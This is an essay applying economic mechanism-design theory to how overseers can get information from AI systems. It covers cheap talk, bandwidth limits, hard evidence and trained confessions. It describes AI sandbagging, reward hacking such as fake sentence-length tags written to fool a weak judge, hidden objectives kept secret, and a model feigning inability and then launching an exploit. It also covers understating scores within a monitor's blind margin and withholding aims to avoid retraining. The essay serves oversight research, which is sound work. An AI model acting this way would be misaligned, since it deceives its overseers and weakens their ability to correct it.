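# Eliciting information from AI systems when communication and inspection are limited

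## The overseer's problem and the assumption of full disclosure

Elicitation is the problem of getting information from someone who has it and may have reasons not to share it. Economists worked out the theory for bidders, sellers, managers and employees. It also applies to an AI system whenever a person or institution must act on what the system knows, such as whether the code it wrote is safe to run or how far it could get with a cyberattack. The overseer (economists say "principal") is the party that wants the information and sets the rules of the exchange. The AI's private information is whatever it knows that the overseer does not, including facts about itself such as its abilities, its aims and its recent actions.

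*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains why an agent built on a language model ends up with private information even though its owner has every file. The agent works from a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and a supervisor who handed it a subtask has not seen what passed through that window. The agent's behaviour comes from numerical weights that the owner can print out but can hardly turn back into a procedure. When the agent explains a decision, it typically composes the explanation afterwards, and the supervisor doesn't see the reasoning that came before the decision. An overseer could log and read much of this, but reading it all would take a lot of work, and the agent may have shaped what there is to read.

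The overseer has powers that an employer lacks. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out that an AI may know more than its designer about its own objective and abilities, but the designer still controls the AI's tools, communication channels and computing resources, and whether it runs at all.

The UK government funds research on this through the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the project's research agenda, lists as an open problem how increasingly strategic models will choose what to reveal, and whether an overseer can design rules under which they reveal more. One subproblem is whether limiting the form of a message could increase the amount of information that a misaligned AI finds it best to send. The institute describes the sycophancy and deception of current models as "arguably" evidence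 of strategic behaviour. The hedge seems right, since a model might flatter its user out of trained habit rather than strategy.

### In what sense an AI has preferences

The theory starts from what each party wants, so it needs an account of what it means for an AI to want something. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper written with Alignment Project funding, offers three readings. On the literal reading, a model's preferences are whatever its training reinforced. The metaphorical or "as-if" reading makes no claim about how the model works internally. If its choices are stable and consistent enough, an outsider can describe them as though the model were maximising some quantity. On the normative reading, preference maximisation is a standard of coherent agency, and AI systems that compete in markets should come to approach it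 because others can make money by exploiting inconsistent choices.

The as-if reading is enough for nearly everything that follows, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT models often passed standard consistency tests when allocating resources, and others in which larger models made fewer circular choices (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). They add in a footnote that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. If an AI's aims shift with the wording of its instructions, any result about them applies only to a particular prompt, and an overseer who measured them in a test cannot assume the measurement holds in deployment.

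Bergemann and colleagues count as a "report" any behaviour before deployment, verbal or not, on which the overseer can base its treatment of the AI, including evaluation scores, a proposed action awaiting approval, an interview, or a track record under probation. Deliberately failing a test is therefore a false report. An AI can also make a false report without understanding its situation. If developers repeatedly retrain or remove the models they catch misbehaving, the misbehaviour they miss survives, and this selection can favour models that behave well only under observation.

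### A running example

Suppose the fact that matters to the overseer is a number θ, the state, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It could be the share of a codebase that needs rewriting. The AI knows θ. The overseer chooses an action a and suffers a loss of (a − θ)², which rises steeply as the error grows. The AI's own loss is (a − θ − b)², so it prefers the action θ + b. The number b is its bias, the distance between the action it prefers and the action an overseer who knew θ would prefer. Bergemann and colleagues use the same quadratic losses in most of their applications. They concede that the setting is oversimplified, but it captures the two features that matter here, that the right action depends on the facts and that larger mistakes are worse.

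Suppose first that the AI sends no report. The overseer's expected loss from action a is then

(a − 1/2)² + 1/12.

The first term is the loss from aiming away from the middle. The second is the variance of θ, which no action can reduce. So the best action is 1/2, and the loss is 1/12, about 0.083. An overseer who learned θ exactly would have no loss, so the value of the AI's information in this example is 0.083.

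Now suppose the overseer asks for a number and acts on whatever number the AI names. The AI names θ + b, and the overseer loses b². With b = 0.1 the loss is 0.01, far less than under silence, even though every report is false. With b = 0.3 the loss is 0.09, and the overseer would have done better not to ask.

### The revelation principle

"Name a number and I will do it" is a simple mechanism. A mechanism is a set of rules, fixed in advance, for which messages the AI may send, what the overseer checks and what follows from each message. An overseer could design endless others, with several rounds of questions, audits and penalties, and comparing them one by one seems hopeless. In the 1970s economists found a way to avoid this comparison. Allan Gibbard proved a first version of the result in 1973, several others independently extended it by 1979, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general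 form.

The revelation principle is the theorem that a truthful mechanism can achieve any outcome that some mechanism achieves in equilibrium, where no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In the truthful mechanism, each party reports all its private information and none can do better by lying, a property called incentive compatibility. When the parties also take actions, the term covers obedience too, meaning that the AI does best by reporting truthfully and then acting as told. Bergemann and colleagues stress that the rules must also deter lying and disobeying in combination, as when an AI pretends to be less capable than it is and then takes a dangerous action it was supposedly unable to take.

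*Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) gives roughly the following proof. Suppose that under any given mechanism, an AI with private information t does best by sending the message m(t), which may be a lie, an evasion or a code. A new mechanism can ask the AI for t directly, work out m(t), and produce the outcome the old rules attached to m(t). If the AI reported some false t′, it would get the outcome of m(t′). But it could have sent m(t′) under the old rules, and it preferred m(t). Truth is therefore its best report, and the outcome is the same as before. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself". The AI has no reason to lie to the new mechanism, which already uses the message the AI would have chosen.

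In the running example with b = 0.1 and a true state of 0.4, the AI reports 0.5 under the original rule and the overseer chooses 0.5. Under the truthful version, the overseer promises to add 0.1 to whatever the AI reports, so the AI reports 0.4 and the overseer again chooses 0.5. (If the overseer does not know b, the AI must report that as well.) Every report is now honest, but the overseer's loss is still 0.01. The principle guarantees only that the overseer can require honesty without increasing its loss.

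The revelation principle makes the overseer's search manageable. The overseer can consider only truthful schemes, each of which must satisfy a list of inequalities stating that no one gains by lying. Myerson illustrates this with a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100, all equally likely and privately known. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. This seemingly fair rule rewards lying, since a seller with a value of $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. Among plans that treat both sides alike, the one that trades most often while keeping both honest still gives up some worthwhile deals: when exactly one side is eager to trade (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), the deal goes through with probability 5/6. The eager seller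 then expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying. By the revelation principle, the constraints that cause these lost deals apply to every bargaining procedure, however many rounds it has.

### What the principle assumes

The proof is that short because it makes strong assumptions, the first being unlimited communication. The AI must be able to report everything it knows, and an exact value of θ alone takes infinitely many bits. Bandwidth is the number of different messages that can pass between the AI and the overseer, measured in bits, so k possible messages are log₂(k) bits. Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* shows that full reporting can be very wasteful even when everyone is honest. Suppose two people each value an object at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it should go to whoever values it more. Announcing both values takes 4 bits, but 2 bits are enough. The first person says only whether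 their value is "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3). After "low", the second person takes the object unless their own value is 0, and after "high", they take it only if their value is 3. The object always goes to someone who values it at least as much as the other person does. The saving matters far more in auctions for bundles of goods, because the number of possible bundles grows exponentially with the number of goods.

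Asking for less can also change participants' incentives. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) distinguishes two cases. If participants submit complete reports in sealed envelopes and the designer opens only some of them, their incentives are the same as under full reporting. If the designer instead asks questions one at a time, participants are in a game with several moves, and someone who would have told the whole truth in a single report may no longer do so. An AI that files a complete log, of which the overseer reads only a few pages, is closer to the first case, while an AI being interviewed is in the second.

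The principle also assumes that processing information takes no effort. Someone has to compute the AI's best strategy and carry it out, and someone has to digest the report. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the truthful mechanism is simple, fast or even computable. Segal adds that the informed party may itself need to expend effort to work out what it knows. Friedrich Hayek made a related objection to central planning in 1945, arguing that nobody can first send all the knowledge in an economy to a central board and then wait for orders. He wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot. Deciding locally does beat reporting to the centre in some settings, but a decision left to an AI will reflect its bias b.

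The principle also requires commitment, the overseer's ability to bind itself beforehand to how it will respond to each message. The truthful version of the running example depends on this. Once the overseer has heard an honest 0.4, it would rather do 0.4 than add the 0.1 it promised, and an AI that expects this will say 0.5 instead. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, work out what replaces the principle when the designer cannot fully bind itself. The rules must then also fix how much the designer learns, because it may later use anything it learns. The temptation is greater with AI systems than with people because, as the UK AI Security Institute observes, a developer can respond to what an AI reveals by retraining it, which changes the aims that led it to answer as it did. A model that foresees this may have reason not to reveal those aims.

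Less obviously, the overseer must know which lies are possible. The textbook theorem assumes that any type of agent can imitate any other. Suppose instead that an AI of type A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, but A cannot pass for C. All three want some permission, and the overseer wants to grant it to B and C only. The rule "grant it to whoever presents as C" works, although B gets it by lying. A truthful mechanism would have to grant the permission to those who report B, and then A would report B too. Requiring honesty therefore leaves the overseer worse off, and the principle fails. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism in such cases is NP-hard (no known method solves all large instances in reasonable time), even with only two possible outcomes. The principle still holds under some restrictions on lying,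 including the one Bergemann and colleagues adopt, in which an AI can hide abilities but cannot fake them.

With several AIs, a mechanism can have more than one equilibrium, and the revelation principle guarantees only that the good one exists. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium it likes best. In his simplest case, two agents each hold one private bit and gain by using the same reporting rule. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. Adding a third message that beats every lie, and is in turn beaten by the truth, leaves truth as the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism can't include that message because it accepts only reports of the bit itself. Whitmeyer also shows that a designer who can make unrestricted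 payments can avoid the problem almost entirely, at least when the agents' private information is independent and concerns only their own payoffs.

### Three limits on the overseer

An overseer of AI systems faces three separate shortages. One is limited bandwidth, which restricts how much information reaches the overseer and so removes the assumption of unlimited messages. This limit matters even when b = 0 and the AI is entirely honest, because a short message cannot specify θ exactly.

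When inspection time is limited, the AI can still send as much as it likes, but the overseer may be able to verify only ten pages out of a thousand. This setting drops the assumption that the overseer can process everything it receives. The AI's bias b matters a great deal here, because an AI with b = 0 has no motive to put anything false in the 990 pages the overseer can't verify.

The third shortage is the cost of reading internals. An overseer can bypass the report and examine the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works), for instance with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. Each reading costs money and can be wrong. This undermines the assumption that the set of possible lies is known, because which false reports the AI can get away with now depends on which readings the overseer buys and how accurate they are.

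None of the three affects commitment, which an overseer can have or lack regardless of its budget. But the three interact, and easing one can make another worse. A wider channel lets the AI send more information about θ, but an overseer with time to read only ten pages will also leave more pages unread.

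## One short report from the AI

The simplest exchange between an AI and an overseer is a single message. The AI knows the facts and picks one message from a list of k, and the overseer acts on that message. We can use the running example, where θ can be any number between 0 and 1 and the loss is squared error, to calculate how much the overseer loses because the AI can send only one of k messages.

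### What an honest AI loses

Suppose b = 0, so the AI wants what the overseer wants, but the AI can send only one bit. It does best by saying "low" when θ is below 1/2 and "high" when θ is above 1/2. The overseer then chooses the midpoint of the reported half, 1/4 or 3/4.

The same scheme works for any k. The two sides agree beforehand to cut the range into k equal intervals, the AI names the interval that contains θ, and the overseer chooses its midpoint. A number that is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of width w has a variance of w²/12. Here w = 1/k, so the expected loss is

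1/(12k²).

Equal intervals are best because the total loss depends on the cubes of the widths, so widening one interval adds more loss than narrowing another removes.

With one possible message, which is the same as silence, the loss is 0.083. It falls to 0.021 with two messages, 0.0052 with four and 0.0013 with eight. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages and divides the loss by four. The first bit removes three-quarters of the loss from silence, and the third removes less than a twentieth of that loss. So an honest AI can be very brief, at least when the overseer needs a single number. But ten unrelated numbers at three bits each take 30 bits, or about a billion possible messages.

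### What a biased AI can credibly report

Now let b = 0.1 and keep the two-message scheme. At θ = 0.45 the AI is supposed to say "low", which leads to the action 0.25. But it wants 0.55, and "high" leads to 0.75, which is closer, so it says "high". It does the same whenever θ is above 0.4. An overseer who knows the bias infers that "high" now means θ is at least 0.4, and adjusts its actions to 0.2 and 0.7. This moves the AI's switching point down to 0.35, the overseer adjusts again, and the process settles at a cut of 0.3. At θ = 0.3 the AI wants 0.4, which is halfway between the overseer's two actions of 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to distort its report further.

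Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, developed the general theory of cheap talk, in which the choice of message does not itself affect the sender's payoff, the receiver cannot check the message, and the receiver has not committed to any response. They showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

In the running example, the AI always picks the message whose action is closest to θ + b, so the states that lead to any one action form a single interval. Neighbouring actions must also be more than 2b apart. At the boundary c between two intervals, the AI is indifferent between the two actions, so c + b lies halfway between them. The lower action is an average of states below c, so it is more than b below c + b, and the gap between the actions is twice that distance. An exact report would need actions arbitrarily close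 together, so the overseer can't simply believe an exact report.

The indifference condition also fixes the widths. Each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, then N intervals fill the range when

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1,

and w can be positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. For b = 0.05 that expression is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so three is the most the AI can credibly use. Their widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. The overseer chooses 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733, and its expected loss is about 0.0159. The intervals get wider towards the top because this AI always wants a higher action than the overseer does, so its low reports are more believable than its high ones.

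| Bias b | Most intervals N | Bits, log₂(N) | Overseer's loss | Loss with an honest AI and N messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.0093 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.8 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 4.5 | 0.00033 | 0.00017 |

Misalignment therefore caps the usable bandwidth. If an AI has b = 0.05, the overseer learns no more about θ from a thousand-page report than from a choice among three words. For small b, the number of intervals grows with the square root of 1/b, so the overseer has to cut the bias to roughly a quarter of its value to gain one more usable bit.

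Much of this loss arises because the overseer doesn't commit in advance to how it will respond to the report. With b = 0.1, an overseer that binds itself to do whatever the AI names loses only 0.01, compared with 0.031 without that commitment. Such a rule in effect lets the AI decide, which needs a separate comparison.

N is also a best case. For any bias, there is an equilibrium in which the AI's messages mean nothing and the overseer ignores them, and there are others with fewer than N intervals. Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions, that both sides would choose the finest division if they could agree before the sender learns the facts. They also showed that when the two sides do coordinate on that division, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar. But I know of nothing in ordinary training that would make an AI and its overseer settle on it. The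 example also assumes that the overseer knows the bias b and that the AI speaks only once, and several rounds of talk can convey more.

Restricting the form of the message, a possibility the UK AI Security Institute raises, doesn't help in this example if the restriction only removes messages the AI could send. With b = 0.05 and only two messages, the cut falls at 0.4 and the loss rises from 0.016 to 0.023. Random transmission errors are more promising, and economists have found that they can improve welfare in this same quadratic setting. An overseer who knows that a message may be an error reacts to it differently, which changes what the AI gains by exaggerating.

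### Few messages with binding rules and payments

An overseer who can commit to rules and attach payments to messages may be able to remove the incentive to exaggerate, leaving bandwidth as the only constraint. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied incentives under limited communication in 1987. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) works out the best auctions when each bidder can choose from only k possible messages. One motivation for the paper was allocating low-level computing resources, such as routing a single packet, where a bid should take up only a bit or two.

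Their simplest case has two bidders, Alice and Bob, who each value an object at some number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each can send only one bit. Alice says "high" if her value is above 1/3 and "low" otherwise, and Bob does the same with a threshold of 2/3. If Alice says "high" and Bob says "low", Alice gets the object and pays 1/3. Otherwise Bob gets it, and he pays 2/3 if Alice said "high" and nothing if she said "low". Neither can gain by misreporting, whatever the other does. For instance, if Alice values the object at 0.2, saying "high" could only win it for her at a price of 1/3, which is more than it is worth to her.

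The winner's value averages 0.648 under these rules. Giving the object away at random would yield 0.5, and unlimited communication would yield 0.667, so two bits in total achieve eight-ninths of the possible gain. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that no other one-bit auction does better, even if the bidders are perfectly honest, so the need to give bidders incentives doesn't lower the best achievable average.

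Oddly, the best auction treats two identical bidders differently. The best symmetric version achieves only 0.625. If both bidders report whether their value is above 1/2, they give the same answer half the time, and the auctioneer then has no evidence about whose value is higher. Matching answers are still informative if the bidders have different thresholds. When both say "low", Bob's value averages 1/3 and Alice's 1/6. When both say "high", the averages are 5/6 and 2/3. Bob's average is higher in both cases, so he should win every tie. The same reasoning sets the thresholds. When Bob says "low", Alice should win exactly when her value exceeds his average of 1/3, so that is her threshold. An overseer who gets one bit from each of two copies of a model should likewise consider asking them different questions.

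For any fixed number of bidders, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/k², the rate in the honest example above. A coarse message leads to a wrong allocation only when the values are close, so the mistake loses little value. Symmetric auctions reach the same rate with a larger constant factor. When each bidder has only one bit, the gap between symmetric and asymmetric auctions widens as the number of bidders n grows. For uniformly distributed values, the loss shrinks like 1/n in the best asymmetric auctions and like (log n)/n in the best symmetric ones. Letting bidders send messages in turn reduces the loss, but a single round with messages n times as long does at least as well.

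These results are encouraging about bandwidth, but they depend on payments. The overseer needs something the AI values and must be able to credibly give or withhold it in fine amounts. Otherwise, the cap from cheap talk applies again.

### Channels that are narrow on purpose

Some designers want a narrow channel because a long message can corrupt its reader as well as inform it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a scheme in which an overseer answers hard questions by handing parts of them to many machine-learning assistants or copies of itself, and a new AI learns to reproduce what the whole group does. An input such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail could corrupt one member of the group, which could then pass it on to the others. Christiano's remedy is a low-bandwidth overseer, which accepts only inputs from a finite set. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs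 would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not.

Those numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or two and seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. If the set of possible inputs is finite, someone can in principle look up the overseer's response to each one and check that none corrupts the overseer. At one input per second, checking 10⁸ inputs would take a little over three years, but no computer could check 10³⁰.

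Stuart Armstrong proposed a similar restriction for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. The designers write a short list of answers in advance and the AI picks one. With eight answers, each reply carries three bits, which is too little for an argument in favour of letting the AI out. The designers can also think beforehand about what they would do on receiving each answer. However, a biased oracle can still pick whichever answer suits it. A thousand replies also carry 3,000 bits in total, which might matter if the AI can coordinate its answers across questions.

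The main objection to low-bandwidth oversight is that hard tasks may not split into small enough pieces. For example, translators rely on knowledge that they can't spell out and can use only when they see the whole sentence, so an overseer who sees two words at a time can't use it. Christiano accepted that such an overseer would be worse than a person at some tasks, but thought it could make up for this by learning to use outside resources safely, including human translators. He also thought it could recognise a cat in a picture by reducing the claim that the picture shows a cat to simpler claims about ears and edges, and eventually about single pixels.

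That may work for pictures. But before the AI could learn from people's reasoning, they would have to make it explicit, including reasoning about ethics and decision-making that nobody has managed to formalise. A careless split can also create misalignment, even if it looks sensible. For example, if the AI first answers "What are the user's values?" and then "Which action is best by those values?", it will choose an action optimised for any mistakes in the first answer.

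### Training a model to report on itself

The theory of cheap talk takes the sender's preferences as given. A developer can try to change a model's preferences, at least about what it reports, by rewarding it for describing its own conduct honestly.

Without such training, these accounts are poor. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models abstract descriptions of situations and compared how they predicted they would behave with how they behaved. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them to choose between two situations raised the correlation to 0.22. Asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, which suggests that most of the 0.22 didn't come from knowledge specific to the particular model.

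Agents know more about work they have just done, but they don't always report it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that involved reward hacking, in which agents exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut in its own writing and presented it as a successful strategy. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), nearly every agent that cheated knew what it was doing, but what agents told the user varied widely by model. Agents that partly disclosed the cheating often used neutral language, such as mentioning a "calibration expectation" without admitting that this special case broke the specification. Both studies used other language models to classify the agents' words, so their findings are approximate.

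#### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to give a model a reason to disclose its failures. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a separate report, called a confession. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

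OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Because that is a fraction of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions half the time, and 44% if it did so one time in ten. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

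One experiment used a deliberately weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its true length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all the model's failures.

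Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing the odds. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance, so the hack earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool its judge half the time, but a model that cheated can point to the exact line where it did so, and a judge will usually accept that. As long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a lie.

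I find this convincing for crude cheating but much less so for subtle cheating. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so cleverly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing without being told, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. The model then scores better by confessing to a trivial fault and leaving out the tampering. The incentive to report cheating is therefore weakest when the overseer most needs the information. Giving the judge more computing time than the model would help, as would a large bonus for serious admissions.

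Confessions also have different consequences in training and in deployment. In training, a model's confession doesn't affect the reward for its answer, so a model that cares only about reward has no reason to bias it. In deployment, the overseer may respond to a confession by undoing the work or retraining the model. A model that cares about those consequences is again in the position of Crawford and Sobel's biased sender, unless training has made honest confession a habit that it doesn't reconsider.

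Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions changed little. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say outright that the behaviour violated an objective, while the untrained model was more often unsure whether it had misbehaved. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), however, the trained model's confessions seemed worse. The prompt said that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the threshold. The researchers regard most of these as borderline cases. Still, these confessions left out the motive, which an overseer worried about a model's aims would most want to know.

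They also compared how well a separate monitor did with confessions and with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions, but these tests mostly measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which a confession isn't designed to report. Confessions also work for models that write no reasoning. However, their format is rigid, so a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out something nobody thought to ask about.

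#### Other ways to train the report

A method that requires far fewer resources also works surprisingly well. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them the assistant gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it told the truth when the user asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost or getting a student to reveal an email address, and told it to keep the objective secret.

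The original model denied having a hidden objective every time. The fine-tuned model admitted it reliably enough for detection to reach an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms), and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of control cases. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. On three of the four tasks, this remained true even when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use if questioned. The fine-tuned model carried out the hidden objective as well as the original did.

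Li and colleagues got the most information by opening with a multiple-choice question and then asking for details. When they dropped the opening question and asked more openly, the model denied or refused more often. A narrow first message can therefore increase what an overseer learns, though probably because language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, a mechanism the economic theory doesn't consider. Questions about harm worked less well. Some of the hidden objectives weren't obviously harmful, and the researchers suspect that training has made models reluctant to call themselves "unsafe". A larger caveat is that these objectives came from the prompt. A model that acquired its objectives in training might reveal them less readily, and might not even be able to describe them.

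An AI can also report misbehaviour without being asked. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to raise a flag when they covertly misbehaved, a report of little more than one bit. Across 15 test environments, the rate of undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1 and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents were instructed to misbehave during training, but they also learned to flag misbehaviour in scenarios without such instructions. Lee and colleagues found that an adversary who knows about the defence can weaken it, and that it works best alongside a separate monitor because the two tend to catch different attacks.

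All of these methods change the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so they could in principle make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) leaves those weights unchanged by training an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches on only for the audit.

A model that is more willing to confess may also confess falsely. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained student models to imitate teachers, 14 of which had deliberately implanted quirks, and then asked the students about themselves. Confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control student, whose teacher had no implanted quirk, also gave a specific confession that sounded misaligned. The confession matched none of the implanted quirks, and its details were largely determined by the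 question. An overseer therefore can't treat a detailed confession as proof and needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says.

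## Evidence the AI can withhold but not forge

Economists use the term hard evidence for a proof, document or test result that the sender can withhold but can't fake. If an AI says it can find a certain kind of software flaw and then finds one, the overseer doesn't need to trust the AI or do further work to verify the claim. A confession isn't hard evidence, however detailed it is, because the AI could have made it up. When the evidence is hard, the overseer knows the message is true but still has to consider what the AI has left out.

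### Why silence can give everything away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that an informed party may disclose everything without being forced to. Suppose an AI's skill at writing secure code is level 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The AI knows its level and can prove it by solving problems of that difficulty. The overseer grants as much access as the AI's expected level warrants, and the AI always wants more.

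If no model discloses its level, the overseer expects a level of 2.5. A level-4 model then gains by proving its level, since it gets access worth 4. Once level-4 models do this, the silent models are at level 3 or below and average 2, so level-3 models disclose as well. The average among silent models then falls to 1.5, which makes disclosure worthwhile for level-2 models. Only level-1 models are left, so the overseer can treat silence as proof of level 1.

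Economists call this process unravelling. The overseer draws the correct inference at each step, without threatening penalties or committing to anything. But it must know what the AI wants it to believe and that the AI has the evidence. The models that gain from standing out must also be able to show evidence that the others can't.

This last condition fails for dangerous abilities. Suppose the overseer gives more access to models that can't carry out a cyberattack. The level-1 model would now gain by revealing its level, but any model can fail a hacking test on purpose, so failing one doesn't prove inability and unravelling never starts.

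### When the AI may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a company's managers may also stay silent because they have learned nothing, and investors can't distinguish this from concealment. Suppose half of all models, regardless of level, have no evidence of their skill. In equilibrium, models at levels 3 and 4 disclose their evidence if they have any, while those at levels 1 and 2 stay silent and are mistaken for models without evidence. The overseer gives every silent model access worth 2.17, which is more than twice what a level-1 model should have and too little for level-3 and level-4 models without evidence.

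If only a tenth of models lack evidence, level 2 goes back to disclosing and silence earns 1.46. Level 2 starts to hide its evidence once the share of models without evidence exceeds a third. So an overseer can improve disclosure just by making sure every model has had the chance to produce evidence.

Some withholding is easy to recognise, such as a refusal to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 60 questions about the practical knowledge involved in creating biological threats. Astra answered 63% correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%, above the baseline. Counting them this way applies the same sceptical inference that drives unravelling. An overseer can't tell deliberately wrong answers from real mistakes, and can't count all wrong answers as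 correct, because every model would then score 100%.

### When the AI can show only some of its evidence

Limited bandwidth also stops unravelling. Suppose an AI has run ten tests on its code, each with an even chance of passing, and wants the overseer to believe that many passed. If the AI can show all ten results, the overseer counts any missing result as a failure, so the AI has no reason to hide a pass. If the overseer has time for only one result, the AI shows a pass, which it can do unless all ten tests failed (a 1 in 1,024 chance). If the overseer treats all passes alike, seeing one reduces the variance of its estimate of the total by only about 1%, compared with 10% for a result that the overseer picks at random.

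The overseer can do better still by publishing an order of priority, asking for test 1 if the AI passed it, otherwise test 2, and so on. An AI that shows test 3 then reveals that it failed tests 1 and 2, which reduces the variance by about 20%. The AI has no reason to skip a pass, because showing a later one would make it look worse by implying more failures. This works only if the overseer can tell the tests apart.

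### Who can pass for whom

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont gave a general model of such situations in 1986. An agent of type t can claim to be any type in a set M(t), which always includes t itself. M(t) contains every type under cheap talk and only t under a perfect test. Information is partially verifiable in the cases between these two.

Requiring honesty can hurt the overseer here, as in the earlier example where A could pass for B and B for C, but A couldn't pass for C. Green and Laffont's condition rules that case out by requiring that if t can pass for t′, and t′ can pass for t″, then t can pass for t″. The revelation principle then holds. Suppose that under some mechanism type t′ does best by claiming to be t″. The truthful version of the mechanism gives t′ the same outcome when it reports t′. Type t could now get this outcome by reporting t′, but it could already have got it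 under the original mechanism by claiming to be t″, and it preferred not to.

Ordinary ability tests satisfy the condition, but monitoring for underperformance can violate it. Suppose a monitor detects underperformance only when a model scores more than 10 points below its ability. A model that could score 80 can score 70 undetected, and one that could score 70 can score 60 undetected, but the first model would be caught if it scored 60. The overseer may then do better by tolerating some understatement and correcting for it than by insisting on honest scores.

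### Honesty and obedience

Bergemann and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. In their framework, an AI's type consists of what it can do, what it wants, what it believes and how much it will learn about the facts before acting. One type can imitate another if it can do everything the other can and its information is at least as precise, meaning it could reproduce the other's information by adding noise to its own. A more capable model can therefore imitate a less capable one, but not vice versa.

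The AI first reports a type it can pass for. The overseer replies with a plan for what to do given each thing the AI might learn, and sets a reward for each action, using minus infinity for prohibited actions. The AI then learns about the facts and acts. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a direct mechanism of this form can achieve any equilibrium outcome of a mechanism with one round of communication. In the direct mechanism, the plan never requires more than the reported type can do, and the AI does best by reporting honestly and following the plan.

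The rules must deter lying and disobedience in combination. Suppose the overseer gives network access to models that can't write an exploit and keeps the others offline. A model that can write one gets a payoff of 5 if it admits this and follows the rules offline, 3 if it feigns inability and then does the routine networked job, and 2 if it admits its ability but breaks the rules offline. Neither lying nor disobeying is worthwhile on its own, but the model gets 9 if it feigns inability and then uses the network to launch an exploit.

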